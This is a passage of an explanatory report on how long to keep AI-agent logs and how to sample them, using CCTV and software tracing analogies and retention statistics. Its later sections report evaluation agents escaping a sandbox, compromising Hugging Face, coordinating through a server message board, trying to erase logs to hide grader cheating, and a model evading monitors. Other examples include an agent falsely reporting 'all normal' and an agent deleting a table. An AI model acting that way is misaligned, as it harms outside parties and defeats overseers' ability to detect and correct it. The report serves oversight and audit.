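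1. Write each new frame to the next slot.
2. After slot 119, return to slot 0 and overwrite the oldest frame.
3. When the trigger fires, copy all 120 frames to the disk, oldest first.
4. Save new frames straight to the disk until the trigger has been inactive for a set time.
5. Go back to step 1.

At 20 kB per frame, this buffer takes up 2.4 MB however long the camera runs. It needs to be larger with interframe coding, because playback cannot start from a frame that stores only its differences from other frames. If every 32nd frame is a full picture, 31 extra slots guarantee ten playable seconds.

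The buffer also has to cover the detector's delay. If the detector takes four seconds to react, a ten-second buffer contains only six seconds from before the burglar appeared.

### Proving that nothing happened

Even with a pre-event buffer, the disk contains no footage from between events. The two-speed camera described earlier records one frame per second during these gaps, so custody staff can prove that nobody entered a cell.

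Between 2am and 3am, for example, the camera stores 3,600 pictures of the closed door, each with its own timestamp. If the camera had failed, some of the pictures would be missing.

How much these pictures prove depends on how quickly somebody could pass the camera. If a person is in view for *t* seconds and the camera stores *f* evenly spaced frames per second, the chance that they appear in at least one frame is:

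*P* = *f* × *t*, up to a maximum of 1

A camera recording one frame per second captures anyone in view for a full second, but it has a 50% chance of missing someone who runs past in half a second. Cohen and colleagues give typical rates of one to six frames per second for background recording and 12 to 25 after a trigger. A sensor, a motion detector or a person watching the screen can trigger the higher rate.

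### Deleting frames after a delay

Another design records everything at the high rate and removes frames later. Cohen and colleagues recommend this for places with frequent activity, where a trigger would be active most of the time. After a fixed period, the recorder deletes frames at regular intervals, and it may also lower the resolution of the remaining frames or compress them more heavily. The period must be long enough for someone to discover an incident and copy the video.

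Suppose the custody suite keeps all twelve frames per second for three days, then one frame per second for the other 28. It would need:

3 × 166 + 28 × 13.8 = 884 GB

This is about a sixth of the 5,142 GB the recorder would need to keep every frame for 31 days. The recorder doesn't select frames by importance, so it cannot miss an event completely unless the event is very brief.

Cisco Meraki, which makes internet-managed cameras, introduced a version of this approach in 2017 that uses motion to decide what to delete. Its cameras record everything, keep the latest 72 hours in full, and then remove segments without motion. The company argued that recording only on motion often misses events, and that waiting to delete lets the software keep more video before and after each movement.

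The feature is still available. Cisco Meraki's *Motion Based Retention* explains that the three-day period gives users time to find events that the detector may have missed because they were far away, were poorly lit or covered less than 5% of the picture. The company's *MV Family Datasheet* also gives the period as 72 hours.

Cisco Meraki's *Smart Retention* describes a different design that the company now also offers. The camera records two streams at once. One has a resolution of at least 1080p, and the camera may delete that stream's motionless parts after 30 minutes. The other has a lower resolution, 540p on many models, but the camera keeps all of it for the full retention period.

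If the detector misses a distant burglar, a user of the older design has three days to find the burglar in full-quality video before all of it is deleted. Smart Retention may keep full quality for only half an hour, but it could keep low-resolution video for a month. A 540p picture has a quarter of the pixels of a 1080p one, so it might show that somebody broke in without showing who.

The second stream also makes false triggers less damaging. A camera with 256 GB of storage at standard quality keeps both streams for 30 days with up to eight hours of motion a day. With 16 to 24 hours of motion, it keeps the high-resolution stream for only ten days but still keeps the second stream for 30. The owner would therefore lose only the older high-resolution footage to a flickering light, whereas in the custody suite the same fault could erase all but the last three days.

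### Tracing requests across servers

When someone places an order on a large website, the request may pass through hundreds of small programs on different servers. Engineers call the record of one request a trace (unrelated to a model's reasoning trace) and each operation within it a span. All the spans in a trace share an identifier, so an engineer can put them together and find which server caused a delay or error.

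The quantity of data can be enormous. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) cites 18.6 to 20.5 pebibytes a day for Alibaba's shopping platform. Even the lower figure is as much data as 126,000 of the custody suites would produce.

Head sampling means deciding whether to keep a request's record, or trace, when the request starts, before its outcome is known. Servers do no tracing work for requests that aren't selected, so it adds very little load. But Jaeger, an open-source tracing program, keeps traces of only 0.1% of requests by default, so if a customer's payment fails, there is a one in 1,000 chance that its trace exists.

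In tail sampling, the software waits until a request has ended, then uses its whole record to decide whether to keep the trace. It can therefore keep every trace with an error or a long delay. Every server has to record all its requests and send the data to a central collector, which must hold each trace until the request finishes. All the spans of a trace also have to reach the same collector, which makes it harder to add or remove collectors as traffic changes.

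The collector can't wait indefinitely. By default, the tail-sampling component documented in Grafana Labs' *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling* waits 30 seconds from a trace's first span and holds 50,000 traces in memory. An agent's run might last for hours, so with these settings the decision to keep or discard its trace would be based on only the beginning. The software company Elastic has added a way to store waiting traces on disk, which it says reduces memory use by up to 65% and allows longer waits, though it takes more processing.

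*Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces* (Ertl, 2021) points out that engineers who leave tracing off until something goes wrong cannot investigate the original failure and have to wait for it to happen again.

### Hindsight

*The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that keeps traces of problems without sending everything to a collector, and compares it to a dashcam that saves recent footage when it detects a jolt. The method, retroactive sampling, works because a server can write data to its own memory with very little overhead. Most of the overhead comes from sending and processing the data.

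Hindsight follows these steps:

1. It gives each request an identifier, which travels with the request from server to server.
2. Every server writes its part of the trace to a fixed area of its own memory.
3. Each server also stores a "breadcrumb", the address of the server that the request came from or went to.
4. If a server detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusual delay, it fires a trigger with the request's identifier.
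5. A coordinator follows the breadcrumbs to find every server that handled the request.
6. Those servers protect their parts of the trace from deletion and send them to permanent storage.

When the memory area is 80% full, the server deletes the least recently used traces, except those that a trigger has protected. The event horizon is the time between writing data and overwriting it.

The researchers tested Hindsight on an artificial system of 93 services, modelled on Alibaba's and running on 544 processor cores. They marked 1% of requests at random as problems, as each request finished, then increased the load to as much as 14,000 requests per second.

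| Method | Problem traces captured complete | Loss of peak throughput | Highest network use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | About 1% | Almost none | 1.4 MB/s |
| Tail sampling | Nearly 100% at 1,000 requests per second, 71% at 2,000, 28% at 3,000 | 14% | 78 MB/s |
| Tail sampling in which servers wait for each delivery | About 78% at 6,000 requests per second | 42% | 72 MB/s |
| Hindsight | 99–100% at every load | Under 3.5% | 2.6 MB/s |

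Tail sampling did badly because the overloaded servers and collector dropped parts of traces. At peak load, 98.8% of the traces it captured were incomplete, and it captured fewer complete problem traces than head sampling did.

In this test, the researchers told Hindsight exactly which requests were problems. The 99–100% therefore measures how reliably Hindsight retrieves data after a trigger fires, not whether a real trigger would detect the problem. The researchers also tested triggers that detected errors and slow responses, but they had deliberately introduced those symptoms.

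In another test, a faulty trigger fired for half of all requests, while two others fired for 0.1% and 1%. The researchers limited network capacity so that Hindsight couldn't collect everything. It still collected nearly all the traces from the two rarer triggers, because it gives each trigger its own share of that capacity. A CCTV owner could similarly give each camera a disk quota, so that a camera repeatedly triggered by a flickering light doesn't overwrite the other cameras' video.

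Hindsight can also save traces of requests other than the one that showed the symptom. In a test on a file storage system, ten long-running requests blocked a queue. The trigger fired on an ordinary read request that had been stuck behind one of them, so a trace of that request alone would not have included the cause. Hindsight also saved traces of the ten requests that had left the queue before it, including the one that had delayed it. By the end of the test, Hindsight had saved traces of all ten long-running requests.

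### Selection under a storage budget

The storage budget limits how many problem traces even an excellent selector can keep. In *SampleHST*, Gias, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested this with 77,577 traces from a cloud data centre, about 5% of which were anomalies. If the budget is 1% of all traces, no method can store more than about a fifth of those anomalies.

SampleHST counts the features of each trace, such as the services it used, and estimates how common that combination has been. It then groups similar traces and gives priority to the rarest groups. These are the results for SampleHST and for random selection:

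| Budget (share of all traces) | Most anomalies that could fit | Anomalies stored at random | Anomalies stored by SampleHST | Share of SampleHST's stored traces that were anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 1% | 10% | 84% |
| 1% | 20% | 1% | 18% | 83% |
| 2% | 40% | 3% | 37% | 86% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% | 91% | 92% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% | 94% | 80% |

SampleHST came close to the maximum at the three smallest budgets, so better selection could have added very little. The owner would have needed more storage to do much better.

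These figures probably overstate how well the method would work for agents. A slower clustering program labelled the anomalies, so the test measured agreement with that program, not whether the stored traces helped anyone fix a fault. The data was also very repetitive, with only 308 distinct traces among the 77,577. Long agent runs rarely repeat exactly, so a method that looks for unusual combinations could flag almost every run.

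### Keeping a little of every request

Newer work has tried to reduce the information lost when software discards a whole trace. Wu and colleagues note that in industrial systems, up to 27.17% of engineers' searches for a trace failed because sampling had removed it. Engineers often want a normal trace to compare with a faulty one, but tail sampling tends to delete normal traces.

Their system, Autoscope, keeps a record of every request but stores only some of its spans. It analyses the program's code to find operations that always occur together, then stores one and infers the others. In tests on two systems, it reduced the data by 81.2% and kept 98.1% of the faulty spans. *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) also keeps a reduced record of every request. It cut storage to an average of 2.7% of the original and network traffic to 4.2%.

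Autoscope's method would not work well for an agent's choices, because no code determines which tool the model will call next. Ertl's partial sampling is easier to adapt. It gives each request one random number, *R*, between 0 and 1, and keeps a span if:

*R* < *r*

Here, *r* is the sampling rate for that kind of span. A company could set *r* to 1 for deletions and 0.01 for everything else. It would then keep a record of every deletion and the complete record of 1% of runs. If the software chose a new random number for each step, it would almost never keep the complete record of a long run.

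Other projects have developed ways to delay the decision. Apache SkyWalking's *Trace Tail Sampling Inside the Storage Engine* (2026) describes a database that stores every trace first, then drops the ones nobody needs when it routinely merges small files into larger ones. This resembles Cisco Meraki's older design, with file merging in place of the 72-hour limit. VictoriaMetrics, which makes monitoring databases, has developed a form of retroactive sampling that keeps the raw data on each server's disk instead of in memory and sends the collector only the data it needs to decide.

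Waiting until a request finishes before deciding whether to keep its trace can still lead to the wrong choice. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request that finished successfully and at normal speed, although its log contained a serious configuration error. Most tail samplers would discard it. Gleaner also reads the log messages, and scores a trace by adding 5 points for each failed operation, 2 for each error message and 1 for each warning, with extra points if the request was slow.

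In tests with 161 deliberately introduced faults, tools that look for the cause of a fault were 42–107% more accurate with Gleaner's 1% sample than with the next-best sampler's. They also did better with that sample than with all the data. This supports analysing fewer traces, but it doesn't justify deleting the rest. Relying on Gleaner's score to preserve evidence would also be risky. The warehouse agent's deletions all succeeded without an error or warning, so they would score zero unless they were slow.

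### Delayed selection for agents

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to agents. *Taming Uncertainty via Automation* (2025) recommends sampling, recording more when something unusual happens, and "smart retention" to limit the volume of agent traces. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes a logger for coding agents that keeps three versions of their activity: the full events, a medium-length account of each session, and one-line summaries. The logger is meant to help a developer follow several agents at once, but an auditor could use the same three versions to find a run quickly and then read it in full.

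An agent can also choose what to delete. In *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability*, Siddharth, Garai and colleagues (2026) tested an IBM agent that recommends and applies sampling policies for software traces. It handled 22 of 30 test scenarios correctly, but when it applied a policy, it chose the best sampling method in only five of nine cases. The agent asks the user before making a change. Asking first would be even more important if the traces recorded agents' own actions, because a poor choice could permanently delete evidence.

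### From Monday to Thursday

Suppose the food warehouse keeps a complete log of every agent run for 48 hours. Following *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), it covers the inputs and outputs of the surrounding software as well as the model's. The run that deleted temp_readings ends on Monday afternoon:

| Time | Event | State of the complete log |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 14:06 | The agent deletes the table and finishes | Available |
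| Monday 14:07 | A sensor tries to add a reading and gets an error | Available |
| Wednesday 14:06 | The 48 hours end | Deleted |
| Thursday 10:00 | The food safety manager looks for the week's readings and finds none | Gone for 20 hours |

The company could also keep a brief permanent record of every run. This might contain the run's number, time and model version, the account it used, and the text of any command that changed data. A third option is to permanently keep the full record of only the runs that a trigger flags.

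On Thursday, the manager could answer these questions from each kind of record:

| Question | 48-hour complete log | Thin record of every run | Full record of flagged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which run deleted the table? | No | Yes | If flagged |
| What did the employee ask for? | No | No | If flagged |
| Had the agent received a warning that the table was in use? | No | No | If flagged |
| What reasons did the agent write down? | No | No | If flagged |
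| Did any other run change the table? | No | Yes | Only if flagged |

A trigger that fires on deletions would have flagged this run, but one that looks for an unusual number of tool calls probably would not. The thin record is kept whether or not a trigger fires, like the custody suite's one frame per second. If the runs are numbered consecutively and none is missing, the manager can check whether any other logged run changed the table.

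The company can't recover the missing details by giving the agent the same task again. *NovaFabric* (2026) calls such a rerun "a new experiment, not a reproduction".

Text is so cheap to store that a 48-hour limit on it makes sense only for other reasons, such as privacy.

A buffer would be much more useful for activations. With the illustrative model from earlier, 1,000 runs a day of 100,000 tokens each would produce about 131 TB of activations a day. At the cloud price used earlier, storage would cost about $6,000 a month if the company kept activations for 48 hours, compared with $93,000 a month if it kept them for 31 days. The company could then permanently keep the activations of the few runs that a trigger flagged within the 48 hours.

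### When the symptom comes too late

Every form of delayed selection depends on somebody or something detecting the problem before the data disappears:

time until the trigger fires + time to protect the data < length of the buffer

Zhang and colleagues designed Hindsight for problems whose symptoms software can detect soon after the cause. They also tested late triggers. With a very small buffer of 10 MB per server, Hindsight captured nearly all the traces if the trigger fired immediately, 58% if it was half a second late, and under 20% if it was 0.6 seconds late. With 100 MB, it captured over 90% at a delay of three seconds but under 20% at 6.4 seconds. The researchers expect the default buffer of 1 GB to last about a minute.

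The decline is steep because the server deletes old data in roughly the order it arrived. A buffer that is slightly too short can therefore lose nearly every record of a slow problem. The length isn't constant either:

event horizon ≈ size of the buffer ÷ rate of new data

If a fault makes servers produce twice as much data, the buffer lasts half as long when engineers need it most. Hindsight can compensate by tracing only half of requests, which doubles the event horizon but records no traces for the other half.

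A trace is complete only until the first server deletes its part. The same applies to the record of an agent's run when different organisations hold parts of it. If the warehouse keeps its agent log for 48 hours and its database log for a week, on Thursday the manager can still find out which account deleted the table and when, but not what the agent had been told.

Either a longer buffer or an earlier trigger would have saved the warehouse's log. The sensor's error on Monday at 14:07 was a symptom, and it came almost 68 hours before the manager noticed anything. If that error had made the software preserve every run that used the database in the previous hour, the complete log would have survived. The company would have had to connect the sensor's errors to the agent's log in advance, much as Hindsight connects a blocked request to the earlier ones in the queue.

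Some actions never produce a symptom that software can detect. An agent that reads a patient's file without permission changes nothing and causes no error, and the patient may not find out for years, if ever. Only a record the company keeps without waiting for a trigger, such as a thin log that includes reads or a random sample of complete runs, could contain evidence of the access.

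## Rare events and the cost of a missing record

The chance that a random sample includes the run in which an agent opened that patient's file depends on how many runs the company keeps and how often such runs occur. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million runs a day, and five do serious harm. The company doesn't know which five, and may not hear about any of them for weeks.

### Random samples and triggers

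If the company keeps a random 1% of its runs, it stores 10,000 a day. Each harmful run has a 99% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample includes at least one of the five is:

1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049

That is 4.9%, so the company would save one harmful run about every 20 days.

A trigger can do far better with the same storage. This table compares the random sample with a trigger that has 80% recall and also fires on 1% of harmless runs:

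| | Random 1% sample | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Runs stored per day | 10,000 | 10,004 |
| Harmful runs stored, on average | 0.05 | 4 |
| Chance of storing at least one of the five | 4.9% | 99.97% |
| Chance of storing all five | 1 in 10 billion | 33% |

The last figure, 0.8⁵, matters if each harmful run affects a different customer, because on two days out of three at least one customer would ask for an explanation that the company could not give. If all five runs had the same cause, one record might be enough to find it.

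A recall of 80% is realistic, since Zhang and colleagues measured about that for full review in the Purdue test. The 1% false-alarm rate is optimistic, because the rate in the same review was much higher.

### Events that a trigger never detects

The 33% figure is based on the assumption that the trigger misses runs by chance, independently of one another. In practice, a trigger often misses a run for a specific reason and will miss similar runs too.

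Zhang and colleagues examined ten harmful runs that their full review had caught but their selective review had missed. In five of them, the rules had skipped the action that revealed the harm. These actions were a software upgrade, a Python command outside the rules' list of keywords, a final report that no rule covered, and two mouse clicks. The log identified each clicked item by a number instead of its label, so the rules could not detect what the agent had clicked and would skip the same clicks every time.

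Suppose one of the company's five harmful runs each day is like the cold-store check in which the agent read 9°C and wrote "all normal". The trigger always catches the other four but never catches this one. Its recall is still 80%, but its chance of storing all five is now zero. After 500 days, the company has no record of any of the 500 runs like this one.

A 1% random sample alongside the trigger would have kept at least one of the 500 with a probability of:

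1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.993

The sample is slow, since it takes 69 such runs to reach a 50% chance of keeping at least one. It also nearly doubles the number of records stored. But a single example may be enough to write a new rule, if a reviewer recognises what went wrong. Random sampling may be even more useful for recording agents than for recording burglars, because a company often runs thousands of copies of the same model, which can all make the same mistake.

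A configuration error can hide events just as thoroughly. Anthropic has classifiers meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026, while about 50,000 people produced some 133 million exchanges there. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the classifiers' log had no alerts, whether or not anyone had asked anything dangerous. Finding out what the classifiers would have flagged requires the exchanges themselves, and a 1% random sample would have contained about 1.3 million of them.

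### The rule of three

If reviewers read one day's random sample of 10,000 runs and find no harmful ones, the result suggests that harmful runs are rare, but there could still be some among the runs they didn't read.

If a fraction *p* of all runs is harmful, the chance that *n* random runs include none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest value that remains is the solution of:

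(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if a sample of 10,000 runs contains no harmful ones, the 95% upper limit on the harmful rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300 per million. At a million runs a day, the company could have 300 harmful runs a day, 60 times the true number of five, and still have about a 5% chance of seeing a clean sample. With five harmful runs a day, the sample is clean on 95% of days.

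To lower the limit to five per million, reviewers would need 600,000 clean runs, which is 60 days of sampling. They would also have to recognise every harmful run they read. If they recognised only 80%, the limit from one day's sample would rise from 300 to 375 per million.

The rule also applies to tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a new model, describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from the company's own staff. The model received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is useful, but a kind of misbehaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tests could still occur in up to 56 runs per million. That limit holds only if real tasks resemble the simulated ones. OpenAI cautions that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

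### Estimating the total from selected records

A company that keeps records of different kinds of runs at different rates cannot estimate the total number of harmful runs just by counting the harmful runs in its records. It also needs each run's inclusion probability, the chance that its scheme keeps the record of that run.

Over 100 days, the company has 500 harmful runs. The trigger catches 400 of them and misses the other 100. The company keeps every run that fires the trigger (an inclusion probability of 1) and a random 1% of the rest (an inclusion probability of 0.01). On average, it will have records of 401 harmful runs, 400 from the trigger and one from the sample.

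The Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians, weights each record by one over its inclusion probability, π:

estimated total = sum of 1 ÷ π over the harmful runs in the store

Here, that gives:

400 × (1 ÷ 1) + 1 × (1 ÷ 0.01) = 500

The one record from the random sample counts as 100 because the company kept, on average, one in every 100 records like it. Ertl applies the same weighting to software traces. Each record has to include its sampling rate, or nobody can calculate its weight later.

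The estimate is right on average but can be far off in any one period. For a count, Ertl's variance formula gives (1 ÷ π) − 1 for each run, which is zero for runs that fire the trigger and 99 for the others. The 100 undetected runs therefore contribute a variance of 9,900, or a standard deviation of about 100. The sample has a 37% chance of containing none of them, which would make the estimate 400.

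Without the random sample, the estimate would be 400 every time. The undetected runs would have an inclusion probability of zero, and no weight can compensate for records that could never have existed. This error would not show up in the calculation, because the formula adds up only the stored records and so never divides by zero. Ertl's method does not allow sampling rates of zero for this reason.

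The company could divide 400 by the trigger's 80% recall to get 500, but it would first need to measure that recall using records that the trigger did not choose.

### Missing footage in railway investigations

Police investigations provide some evidence of how often people need a recording and cannot get one. *The Value of CCTV Surveillance Cameras as an Investigative Tool* (Ashby, 2017) examined 251,195 crimes that British Transport Police recorded on the railways between 2011 and 2015. At the end of each investigation, a supervisor had to state whether CCTV had been useful and, if not, why. Only 1.9% of cases lacked an answer.

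| Outcome | Share of crimes |
|---|---|
| Footage was useful | 29.4% |
| Footage did not show the incident | 10.5% |
| Picture quality was too poor | 4.9% |
| Police got the wrong footage | 0.5% |
| No camera covered the place | 29.2% |
| Officers did not request footage | 20.1% |
| Recorder overwrote the footage before police retrieved it | 2.9% |
| CCTV system was faulty | 2.4% |

Police had footage in 45.3% of cases, and it was useful in about two-thirds of those. Overwriting was a fairly small problem overall, but it looks larger among crimes where police either had footage or it had been overwritten. Police had footage for 111,608 of these crimes, and it had been overwritten for the other 7,239, or 6%. Many more investigations had no footage because there was no camera or because nobody asked for it, and more storage would not have helped in either case.

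Missing footage can seriously hinder an investigation. In one study, police solved 55.7% of robberies with useful footage and 8.9% of those without it. The study was not an experiment, so some of this difference may have other causes, such as more witnesses at the robberies with good footage. Footage made no significant difference to whether police solved drug offences, probably because officers usually discover the offence and the offender together.

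Police were more likely to have footage of serious crimes than of minor ones, but footage of serious crimes was no more likely to be useful. Footage was also less likely to be available or useful when the time of the crime was uncertain, as when a bicycle disappears during a working day. An uncertain time is less of a problem with an agent's log, because a computer can search a day of text for the name of a deleted table in seconds.

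The railways have unusually many cameras. Ashby's data do not distinguish continuous recorders from motion-triggered ones, so they cannot show how many crimes a trigger missed. An Australian study, *How do police use CCTV footage in criminal investigations?*, found that two-thirds of investigators received footage of a suspect but only a third received footage of the incident. Much of the useful evidence came from other moments, which a camera set to record only when it detected the crime might have missed.

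### How the Hugging Face incident came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to realise that something serious had happened. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a model to sort through its security records, and a combination of signals in them revealed the intrusion. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible.

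OpenAI had already received two alerts about the agents' activity inside its own systems. On 27 June, according to its technical report, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. Staff traced the scan to the evaluation and found that agents were using a software server as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the same server failed, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff took the server offline and preserved its storage, but the incident response leaders still did not see the significance of the messages.

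A third alert, on 19 July, concerned unusual requests involving accounts and permissions. Nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face, and making that connection took records from both companies. On 20 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account.

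Hugging Face had rebuilt the timeline of the intrusion from a log of more than 17,000 events by the time it published its account on 16 July. It used AI agents to analyse the log, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning traces, actions and outputs from millions of past training and evaluation runs, and found that some models had tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the automated grader. None of the attempts that OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received.

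Old records mattered because the behaviour started long before the intrusion. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the server asking other agents for a file. If OpenAI had deleted each run's records after 30 days, the records of that run would have disappeared on 11 June, more than five weeks before anybody connected the agents to Hugging Face.

Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, two days after OpenAI made the incident public. By the next day, it had identified three incidents in which Claude had affected outside organisations. SecurityWeek reports that this search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch. Anthropic came across that batch in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth incident in it, which dated from January.

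The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic says this search found the same four incidents. In effect, the company had applied a poor trigger, discovered the mistake and applied a better one to the same runs. It could do this seven months after the January incident only because it had kept the transcripts.

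### How often agents misbehave seriously

The five harmful runs per million are an assumption. Published rates vary enormously, partly because companies count different things.

OpenAI reported in March 2026 that it had monitored tens of millions of coding-agent runs by its staff over five months. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. "Tens of millions" means at least 20 million, so the rate of these alerts was at most 50 per million. No real conversation triggered an alert of the highest severity. By the rule of three, zero in 20 million is still consistent with a rate of up to 0.15 per million, or about one a week at a company with a million runs a day.

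An online summary called *Claude Code* gives a lower figure for Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of a model covering up its actions in fewer than one in a million transcripts, and none from the final version of Claude Mythos Preview.

The incident rate in Anthropic's search for evaluation incidents depends heavily on which transcripts are counted. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 21 per million, while four in 481 million is less than 0.01 per million, about 2,500 times lower. The 141,000 were cybersecurity tests that Anthropic believed had internet access, and the 481 million included many runs in which such an incident was unlikely. A company should look for a rate from work similar to its own. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, the rate was nine runs in 43.

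All these figures count only what a monitor or reviewer detected. OpenAI said that its monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately. That is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and the monitor could miss the same subtle cases. According to OpenAI's technical report, its monitoring of reasoning had also concentrated on coding by staff, whereas the Hugging Face incident began in research evaluations. A rate of zero in staff coding was therefore no evidence about the rate in research evaluations.

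Detection may also get harder. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra controls its reasoning trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write incriminating information in it. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when instructed to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI notes that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often overall.

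### When a record is worth keeping

A company should keep a record for another year if:

*p* × *L* > *S* + *E*

Here, *p* is the chance that somebody will need the record during the year, and *L* is the loss from not having it. *S* is the cost of storing the record, and *E* is the expected loss from exposing it, for example through a leak.

*L*, the loss from lacking a log, is usually smaller than the damage the agent did. If an agent deletes data worth $5 million, the data is gone with or without a log. *L* might be an insurance claim the company cannot support, or a second deletion it could have prevented if it had understood the first.

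Take a run with 4 MB of text and an *L* of $1 million. At the cloud price used earlier, the text costs $0.0011 a year to store. Ignoring exposure, the threshold is:

*p* = 0.0011 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.1 × 10⁻⁹

The threshold is about one in a billion per year. At the company with five harmful runs per million, suppose an auditor needs the record of one harmful run in ten. The chance that any given run's record will be needed is then one in two million, about 450 times the threshold. Storage would be worth its price even if *L* were only $2,500. Keeping a full year of runs would take 1,460 TB and cost about $400,000 a year, so the archive would pay for itself if it prevented one $1 million loss every two and a half years.

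A trigger hardly affects this decision. Of the 10,004 runs that fire it each day, one in 2,500 is harmful, compared with one in 990,000 of the other runs. Both rates are far above one in a billion, so the company should keep the text of both groups.

The conclusion is different for activations, which would cost about $360 a year to store for a million-token run on the illustrative model used earlier. That cost raises the threshold to one in 2,800. If the company would need the activations of every harmful run, it should keep them for runs that fire the trigger, which only just exceed the threshold, and delete the rest.

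Exposure can cost much more than storage. Suppose each stored run has a one in 100,000 chance per year of leaking, and a leak costs $1,000. *E* is then one cent, nine times the cost of storage, and the threshold rises to about one in 90 million. The text is still worth keeping. But if the runs contain medical details, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of a leak that costs $10,000, *E* is $1 and the threshold is one in a million. A run with a one in two million chance of being useful is then not worth keeping, however cheap storage is. These leak figures are invented, and a company would have to estimate its own from the kind of data its agents handle.

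### Records that nobody reads

One objection to keeping everything is that records have little value if nobody reads them, and nobody can read a million runs a day. Huo and colleagues note that most of a long run is irrelevant to any given failure. A run of 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words, which takes a person around five hours to read. The trigger alone would give the company's reviewers 10,000 runs a day. Even at ten minutes per run, the reviews would take about 200 people working full time, and they would find four harmful runs a day.

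Having a model do the reading would be cheaper. In the Purdue test, reviewing every action averaged 47,800 tokens per run. At $1 per million tokens, reviewing a million runs a day that way would cost about $48,000 a day. Storing one day's text for a year would cost about $1,100. Reviewing only selected actions would cut the review cost to about $15,000 a day. People would then have to check the results, and at the test's error rates, the full review would flag about 118,000 harmless runs a day.

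Outside reviewers have even less capacity. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days to form their own view of the Hugging Face incident. They could have read only a tiny part of the record themselves.

The objection is right about monitoring, where a warning that nobody reads in time is useless. It is much weaker for audit, because an auditor usually starts from a complaint, a missing table or a stolen credential. That points to a time or an account, and the auditor reads only the few runs connected with it. Similarly, railway police request only the footage that covers a reported crime.

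The break-even rule can include the chance that nobody ever looks. Suppose the company investigates only one harmful run in 100, and the record helps in 65% of those investigations, the share in which available footage was useful in Ashby's study. The chance that a given run's record will help is then:

0.000005 × 0.01 × 0.65 = 3.3 × 10⁻⁸

That is about one in 30 million, which is still 30 times the threshold when only storage is counted and three times the threshold when one cent of exposure is included.

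Unread records can also become readable later, as Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows. But a company cannot assume that a suitable model will be available when it needs one. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its log with commercial models, whose safety systems blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. It had to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Claude also refused some of Zhang and colleagues' review requests, mostly for runs that really were malicious.

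People can also read a record without understanding it. OpenAI's staff investigated the 27 June alert, found the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue. They could have identified the problem from their records three weeks before the company connected its agents to Hugging Face.

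## How long records are kept and what limits keeping more

OpenAI and Anthropic could search months of old transcripts in the summer of 2026 only because nobody had deleted them. Many records don't last that long, and even a good recording is no use to an investigator once it is gone.

### The discovery delay

Suppose a company keeps each record for *R* days, and problems take an average of *m* days to come to light. If an undiscovered problem is equally likely to come to light on any day, the delays follow an exponential distribution, in which short delays are the most common but a few are very long. The share of needed records that still exist when somebody looks for them is:

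share preserved = 1 − e^(−*R* ÷ *m*)

With 31 days' retention and an average delay of 30 days, the share of needed records still available is 1 − e^(−31 ÷ 30) = 0.64. More than a third are gone, even though the company keeps records for slightly longer than the average delay.

| Retention period | Preserved if the average delay is 30 days | Preserved if it is 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 21% | 7% |
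| 15 days | 39% | 15% |
| 31 days | 64% | 29% |
| 90 days | 95% | 63% |
| 180 days | 99.8% | 86% |
| 365 days | Over 99.9% | 98% |

If the delay before a record is needed follows an exponential distribution, a company has to keep records for about three times the average delay to preserve 95% of the ones it needs, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. That means keeping them for 90 days if the average delay is 30 days, or 270 days if it is 90.

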